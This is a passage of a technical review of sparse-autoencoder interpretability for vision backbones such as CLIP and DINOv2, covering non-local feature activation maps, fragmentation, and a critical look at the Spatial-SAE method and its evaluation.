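To estimate how often activation maps are misleading, Han and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of a 24-layer CLIP model, using 500 million ImageNet patches. They inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand and marked a feature as non-local if the patches where it fired most strongly were in a different place from its ERF.

Non-local features were scarce before layer 9, and all of them fired only on the CLS token, so a patch overlay would have been blank rather than misleading. The number of non-local features then rose sharply and peaked at about 14 out of 100 at layer 22. The features at these depths included abstract ones such as "three" and "knight armour".

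The trend fits the way attention moves information between patches, but the 14% is approximate. If the 100 features were a random sample, the true share at layer 22 could be from about 9% to 22%. However, they are the first features in a Matryoshka SAE, where nested training favours general patterns, so they aren't typical of the whole dictionary. Narrower features later in the dictionary might be non-local more or less often.

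The count is also subjective, as the authors acknowledge. If a feature peaks on a dog's ear because of the dog's nose, one reviewer could call it local and another non-local. The authors suggest developing automatic criteria. One option is to measure the distance between the centre of the activation map and the centre of the ERF, although this would work poorly for a feature with several causes spread across the image.

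All the results come from one CLIP model, and some may be peculiar to it. Ma and colleagues tested a CLIP model with the same architecture and found that the outlier background patches had vectors more than four times as long as those of other background patches. The bare-floor patch where the despair feature peaks could be one of these outliers. Repeating the count on a backbone with register tokens would show how many non-local features remain without outliers.

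A larger count using ERFs would take much more computation than displaying ordinary activation maps. One pass through the backbone and the SAE gives activation maps for every feature in an image, but each ERF needs its own backward pass. Five images for each of 16,000 features would take 80,000 backward passes. Each ERF still takes far less computation than a map from Fel and colleagues' masking method, which needs 8,000 runs.

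### Most overlays pointed to the right place

Han and colleagues flagged about 14 of the 100 features at layer 22 as non-local, and such features were most common at that layer. The unflagged features include one for human faces and one for frowning faces, which fire on the faces themselves. So for most of the features inspected, the overlay was a reasonable guide to where the evidence was, even after 22 layers of mixing.

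Although the layers mix information between patches, each layer adds to a patch's old vector instead of replacing it, so earlier information can survive. Joseph and colleagues found that central patches in CLIP have more active features than those near the edge, and that this difference persists up to the last layer. The vectors therefore retain at least some information tied to their place in the image.

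An unflagged feature can still have the wrong label. If the roaring-face feature peaks on the mouth and its ERF covers the mouth, eyes and nose, a reviewer might reasonably consider the locations consistent, but someone who saw only the overlay could still call the feature "open mouth". An ERF on a cat's flank also doesn't show whether the feature represents fur or the cat. Han and colleagues counted errors about location, so the share of features that people would misname from overlays could be well above 14%.

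The count also gives every feature equal weight, although some, such as DINOv2's Elsewhere features, matter much more to a classifier than others. Weighting each feature by its contribution to the model's output would show how much of the evidence behind a classification comes from non-local features.

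## Whether the autoencoder itself breaks regions into pieces

Attention can move a feature's activation away from its cause, but it doesn't obviously explain why activation maps often have gaps. A feature for grass, for example, may fire on most of a lawn but skip several patches in the middle. Mencattini and colleagues argue that SAE training is partly responsible. Their modified SAE takes neighbouring patches into account, and its maps have fewer gaps and match labelled regions better. However, it reconstructs the backbone's activations much less accurately, so its maps may be less faithful to the backbone.

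### Holes and patchwork

The paper uses "fragmentation" for several related problems. A feature's map can have holes inside the object it should cover, neighbouring patches of one region can have different features, and one concept can be split across several features, none of which covers it alone. In its DINOv2 examples, standard SAEs often give broken maps for ceilings, water, grass and swimming pools.

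Fragmentation can change how people label a feature. Suppose a feature for cars fires on the wheels and windows, while other features cover the doors and bonnet. Most people would label the first feature as a feature for parts. A dictionary that splits objects across features in this way could therefore look like a dictionary of parts and textures.

Some holes have a known cause called absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example from language models, in which a general feature for female names stops firing on "Lily" because another feature is specific to that name. The sparsity penalty favours this because it is smaller for one active feature than for two. Similarly, a grass feature might not fire on patches with dandelions if a more specific feature fires there. A researcher could check for absorption by looking for another feature that fires exactly in the hole.

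### Shuffling four patches

In an example row of four patches, the first two show grass and the last two show sky. Each patch has one active feature, and the sparsity penalty has a weight of 0.1.

| Patch | Reconstruction error | Active feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass 1 | 0.2 | Grass, strength 3 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Grass 2 | 0.3 | Grass, strength 3 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Sky 1 | 0.1 | Sky, strength 2 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
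| Sky 2 | 0.4 | Sky, strength 2 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

The total is 2.0. Rearranging the patches as grass, sky, grass, sky doesn't change it, because each patch keeps its own strengths and loss. The total also stays the same if a different feature, such as "green texture", represents the second grass patch with the same strength and error, so training does not favor using a single feature for the whole lawn.

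This doesn't prove that training causes fragmentation. The same encoder processes every patch, so patches with nearly identical activations usually get nearly identical feature strengths. But a limit on the number of active features can give such patches different features. Suppose the SAE keeps only the strongest feature on each patch. On one patch, "grass" scores 2.1 and "green texture" 2.0, and on the next the scores are reversed. The grass feature then drops from 2.1 to 0, although the two activations barely differ. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If activations vary locally in at least as many directions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must switch features between some nearby activations.

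If a loss stands for a negative log probability, adding the losses from different positions is the same as multiplying their probabilities, which treats the feature strengths at those positions as independent. Lubana and colleagues made this argument about language models, where the preceding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) can explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Mencattini and colleagues apply it to image patches.

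### Are neighbouring patches related?

To test the independence assumption, Mencattini and colleagues compared how much of a patch's activation could be explained by its neighbours and by the same number of random patches from the same image. The neighbours explained more. Since both sets come from the same image, the difference must depend on the layout and not just on the subject. Nearby patches also had more similar activations than distant ones at every layer they measured, from the first to the last.

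They also coloured each patch by the main directions in which activations vary, and recognisable regions appeared. When they averaged the activations at each position over many images, the result still resembled the grid. This resemblance may have more to do with how DINOv2 stores position than with objects.

These results concern the backbone's activations, and SAE strengths could inherit the same structure without any special training. Comparing the strengths themselves is more direct. The researchers divided activation maps into patterns ranging from broad ones, which might separate the top half of the grid from the bottom, to the finest, which alternate from patch to patch like a chessboard. They compared the mix of patterns with that of the labelled masks in COCO-Stuff and the scene dataset ADE20K. Standard SAEs had a smaller share of the broad patterns than the masks did, and more than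 four times the share of the finest. This held for all four types of SAE they tested.

Some of that excess is probably legitimate. The masks outline whole objects and regions, so they contain little fine detail. Even a dictionary with accurate features for eyes, wheels and object borders would have more fine patterns than the masks.

### How Spatial-SAE works

The modified version, Spatial-SAE, gives each patch two sets of strengths: a smooth code for content it shares with its neighbours and a local code for the rest. For a patch where a thin pole crosses a wall, the smooth code should represent the wall and the local code the pole. The calculation has five steps:

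1. Take the activations of the patch's neighbours, which are up to 12 patches within two horizontal or vertical steps.
2. Combine them using attention, with weights that depend on the neighbours' average, and encode the result as the smooth code. This step does not use the patch's own activation.
3. Decode the smooth code and subtract the result from the patch's actual activation.
4. Encode the remainder as the local code, using a second encoder and a separate set of features.
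5. Add the two decoded parts to get the reconstruction.

The loss for one image is

loss = ½ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(sᵢ + rᵢ)‖² + λₛ Σᵢ |sᵢ| + λᵣ Σᵢ |rᵢ| + (μ/2)(A + B)

A = Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

B = κ Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

xᵢ is the activation at patch i, sᵢ is its smooth code, rᵢ is its local code, and D is the decoder. |sᵢ| and |rᵢ| are the sums of the strengths in each code, and λₛ and λᵣ are the weights of the two sparsity penalties. The weight μ controls the two spatial terms, A and B. The sums with both i and j run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The constant κ depends only on the grid and is just large enough to stop B from becoming negative. In the TopK version, λₛ and λᵣ are zero.

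A grows when neighbouring patches have different smooth codes, so it penalises fragmentation. In the four-patch example, counting only adjacent patches as neighbours, the original row has one change, from grass to sky, so A = 3² + 2² = 13. The shuffled row has three such changes, so A rises to 39. If "green texture" replaces "grass" on the second patch of the original row, A is 31.

B has the opposite effect on the local code. In the same row, κ is about 3.41. A local feature with strength 1 on all four patches gives B = 13.7, and one with strength 2 on only the second patch gives B = 5.7, even though the squared strengths add up to 4 in both cases. Local features therefore tend to represent isolated details.

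### Synthetic images with known concepts

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in DINOv2, so Mencattini and colleagues first generated artificial activations on a 16-by-16 grid from 256 known directions. They made smooth concepts by blurring random noise and keeping the high values, and they made local concepts from small spots with a chessboard pattern. The data have the same division into smooth and local parts as the probability model behind Spatial-SAE, but they didn't generate the data from that exact model.

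The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better in 300 matched pairs for each type of SAE, covering 60 settings with five random seeds each.

| Type of SAE | Match to true concepts | Firing at the right patches | Less polysemantic | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

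JumpReLU, which learns a separate cut-off for each feature, improved on reconstruction too. So a spatial penalty doesn't always make reconstruction worse.

However, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of each activation separately in these tests, while the standard SAE received only their sum. Spatial-SAE wouldn't have this advantage on real images. To see how much it mattered, the researchers trained a third model that also received the separated parts but had no spatial terms in its loss. Using TopK, this model was better than the standard SAE at firing on the right patches in 98% of the 159 settings.

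A fair test of the spatial terms therefore compares the two models that had the separated parts. The terms improved the same score in 91% of the settings with a weak spatial penalty and in 79% with the strongest. The largest gain in F1 was 6.9 percentage points. When the researchers varied the dictionary size, the number of dimensions and the sparsity, the strongest penalty lowered F1 in a third of the settings. The terms help on this kind of data if their weight is tuned, but most of the near-perfect win rates could come from the extra information.

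### Results on DINOv2

On real activations, Spatial-SAE has to estimate both the smooth and local parts. Mencattini and colleagues used the last layer of DINOv2's base-size model with register tokens, so outlier vectors are unlikely to explain the holes. Each SAE had 3,072 features, with about 16 active per patch. In the TopK version of Spatial-SAE, 14 active features came from a set of 2,688 smooth features and two from a set of 384 local ones.

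They used two main scores for the match with ADE20K's labels:

- **Normalised F1** takes the single feature that best matches each class and divides its F1 by that of a linear classifier trained on the same activations. If the feature scores 0.52 and the classifier 0.80, the result is 65%. The average includes only classes where the classifier's F1 is above 0.6.
- **Region coherence** compares the full lists of strengths at pairs of patches. If patches three steps apart have a similarity of 0.30 within a region and 0.10 across regions, the difference at that distance is 0.20. The score is the average difference over all distances, multiplied by 100.

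For TopK, region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9 and normalised F1 from 57.5 to 65.4. Normalised F1 rose by four to five points for each of the other three types. The researchers chose their settings on ADE20K, which could have inflated these gains. But when they trained new SAEs on COCO-Stuff without further tuning, normalised F1 still improved by 1.4 to 7.1 points, depending on the type.

The F1 score counts only images that contain the class. A feature that fires on both grass and carpet can therefore score as well in photographs of lawns as one that fires only on grass, and its activity in photographs of living rooms doesn't lower its score. The higher F1 shows that the best features cover more of each region, or spill over less, within these images, but it doesn't show that each feature represents only one thing.

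### The loss of fine detail

With 16 active features, the standard TopK SAE explains 70.4% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, and Spatial-SAE explains 52.4%. The standard SAE's lead grows from 11 percentage points for the broadest patterns to 37 for the finest.

The paper's results for other numbers of active features allow a comparison at similar levels of reconstruction:

| TopK version | Active features per patch | Variance explained | Normalised F1 |
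|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 |
| Standard | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 |
| Spatial | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

At 61.1%, Spatial-SAE's lead shrinks to three points, and near 70% it disappears. Spatial-SAE also needs 8 to 16 times as many active features to reconstruct the activations that well. But the standard SAE does not exceed 58.0 at any setting in the paper, so using fewer active features does not bring it to 65.4.

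The authors reply that reconstruction is the wrong measure of success, because better reconstruction can come with more polysemantic features. The argument comes from *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, an earlier paper by three of them (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026). For example, suppose 60% of patches contain both grass and fence, 20% only grass and 20% only fence. An SAE has two features, can use only one per patch, and gets an error of 1 for each concept it omits or wrongly adds.

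| Features in the dictionary | Error, both present | Error, only grass | Error, only fence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grass" and "fence" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Grass with fence" and "grass" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The dictionary with a mixed feature has a third of the error of the one without. *Sparse but Wrong* found the same kind of merging in trained SAEs, and the newer paper adds a general result. For a given number of active features, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest achievable error and may increase it, though the result doesn't give the size of any increase. The detailed calculations assume perpendicular concepts and features that simply add whole concepts together, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification.

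The reply shows that Spatial-SAE could have better features despite its poorer reconstruction, but it isn't evidence that it does, because a bad SAE also reconstructs poorly. The reply is also about concepts that occur together in one activation, whereas Spatial-SAE's extra terms compare neighbouring patches. A simpler explanation for the loss of fine detail is that most of the code has to be smooth.

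### How much coherence is built in?

Two side-by-side patches away from the image's edge share six of their 12 neighbours, so Spatial-SAE computes their smooth codes from partly the same activations. This guarantees some similarity between the codes, even without the penalty on differences.

Mencattini and colleagues tested a version that computes each patch's smooth code from that patch's own activation. In this version, adding the spatial terms raised normalised F1 by a median of 6.53 points and region coherence by 2.51. Predicting the code from neighbouring patches instead added a further 1.95 points of F1 and 2.69 of coherence. Most of the F1 improvement therefore depends on a penalty that directly favours similar codes, not on shared neighbours.

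Region coherence is weak evidence on its own. When the researchers set the penalty to ten times the tested value that gave the best F1, coherence rose by a median of 16 points while normalised F1 fell by 43. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose method encourages neighbouring words to share features, describes a similar risk that features become constant. Its training objective counters this by also discouraging similarity between unrelated samples. Spatial-SAE's loss has no such term, so the penalty weight μ needs careful tuning.

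The local code also makes a difference. As a control, the researchers applied the smoothness penalty to a single code with no local part. At the penalty strength chosen for their main tests, the version with two codes matched the labels better, with a normalised F1 6.12 points higher on average, but its maps were less coherent, with region coherence 2.90 points lower.

### Small parts and borders

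The effect on small parts is unknown. ADE20K's classes are mostly whole objects and surfaces, and region coherence leaves out patches on the boundary between regions, so neither score would reveal a loss of features for eyes, landing gear or object edges.

The autoencoder may lose some small parts and borders. The smooth code for a patch comes only from its neighbours, so an eye that fills one patch can't contribute to that patch's smooth code and has to compete for one of two active local features. A border suits neither code well, because it continues from patch to patch along its length, which the local term penalises, and changes abruptly across its width, which the smooth term penalises. Fel and colleagues found that border features were the most important for segmentation in DINOv2, so losing them could matter.

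The authors say the lost detail lies in fine patterns "where concepts do not live". They judged this using masks of whole objects and regions, but a mask of a fish's eye would contain much finer patterns than a mask of the fish. The body-part labels in FishVista or Part-ImageNet would be a fairer test. Spatial-SAE could still do better on those parts than these concerns suggest, since a fin or a wing often covers several patches and standard features may break it up too.

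### What a language-model rater can judge

To check more than class labels, Mencattini and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that accepts images, to rate the best feature for each class. They gave it the feature's top seven images, each beside a copy overlaid with the activation map, without telling it the class or which SAE had produced the map. The model described what the highlighted regions had in common, then scored from 1 to 10 how consistently they showed one concept and how well the map covered it. Spatial-SAE scored higher on both measures for every type of SAE. On COCO-Stuff, the gains were 0.14 to 0.73 points for consistency and 0.34 to 0.74 for coverage.

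The coverage score is higher for complete and tight maps, which the spatial terms directly encourage. The images were also selected by ranking them on total strength over all patches, which favours large regions. A rater who sees only overlays can't tell whether the highlighted content caused the feature to fire. The ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that the maps look better, but weaker evidence that the labels are right.

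It is also uncertain how well such ratings agree with people's. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a user study to validate their own language-model test, and the model's scores for 14 individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

If the theory behind this reply is reliable enough to excuse poor reconstruction, it also gives a reason to distrust language-model ratings. In the earlier paper, Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of language-model SAEs in which one had no more active features and no more error than the other. The theory suggests that the more efficient SAE should be more polysemantic, but a score based on a language model's explanations gave the opposite order in 89% of pairs, the worst result of any measure they tested. This doesn't prove the score wrong, because the theory describes the best possible SAEs, not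 every trained pair, and the image ratings use a different procedure.

Human tests also give reason to be cautious about confident labels. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants a feature's top images and heatmaps, then asked them to click where it would fire in a new image. Other participants described the feature and rated their confidence. Of the six backbones, DINOv2 had the features people described most confidently, but participants were worst at predicting where those features would fire, scoring 71 where chance is 50.

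Backbones whose features depended on small, concentrated regions did better in that test, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that wider coverage doesn't automatically make features easier to understand. The result is compatible with Mencattini and colleagues' findings, because a map can be both compact and free of holes, and six backbones are a small sample. Running the same clicking test on standard and Spatial-SAE features would show whether the smoother maps improve people's predictions.

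### Are smoother maps truer to the backbone?

A hole in a grass map could be accurate. The backbone may represent that patch differently because it contains a shadow, a dandelion or a bare spot, and a smoother map would hide the difference.

The linear classifier provides some evidence that many holes come from the SAE. It uses the same patch activations as the SAE, yet the best standard TopK features reach only 57.5% of its F1 on average. DINOv2's activations must therefore contain much information about these classes that no single feature captures. A researcher could check a particular hole by applying the grass classifier to the patches inside it. If the classifier still detects grass there, the hole comes from the SAE.

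Filling holes from neighbouring patches can also make a feature fire where its subject is absent. Suppose a dog's paw covers one patch of a lawn. Spatial-SAE's smooth code for that patch comes from the surrounding patches, so a grass feature may fire on the paw. The local code could correct the reconstruction, but the overlay for "grass" would still cover the paw. In a standard SAE, a bright cell at least means that the patch's own activation triggered the feature. Spatial-SAE's smooth features don't guarantee this. Attention has already mixed information between patches, and the smooth features add another source of non-local firing.

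The version that encodes each patch from its own activation may therefore be better for reading overlays. It still has the spatial terms, scores only about two points lower on normalised F1 and reconstructs slightly better.

None of these tests measured whether the new features affect DINOv2's outputs. Researchers could replace the backbone's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and compare the accuracy of a segmentation readout, especially on small objects and near borders. They could also suppress the grass feature only on the patches that Spatial-SAE fills in. If this lowered the readout's score for grass there as much as suppressing the feature does elsewhere on the lawn, that would be good evidence that the filled-in region reflects something the readout uses.
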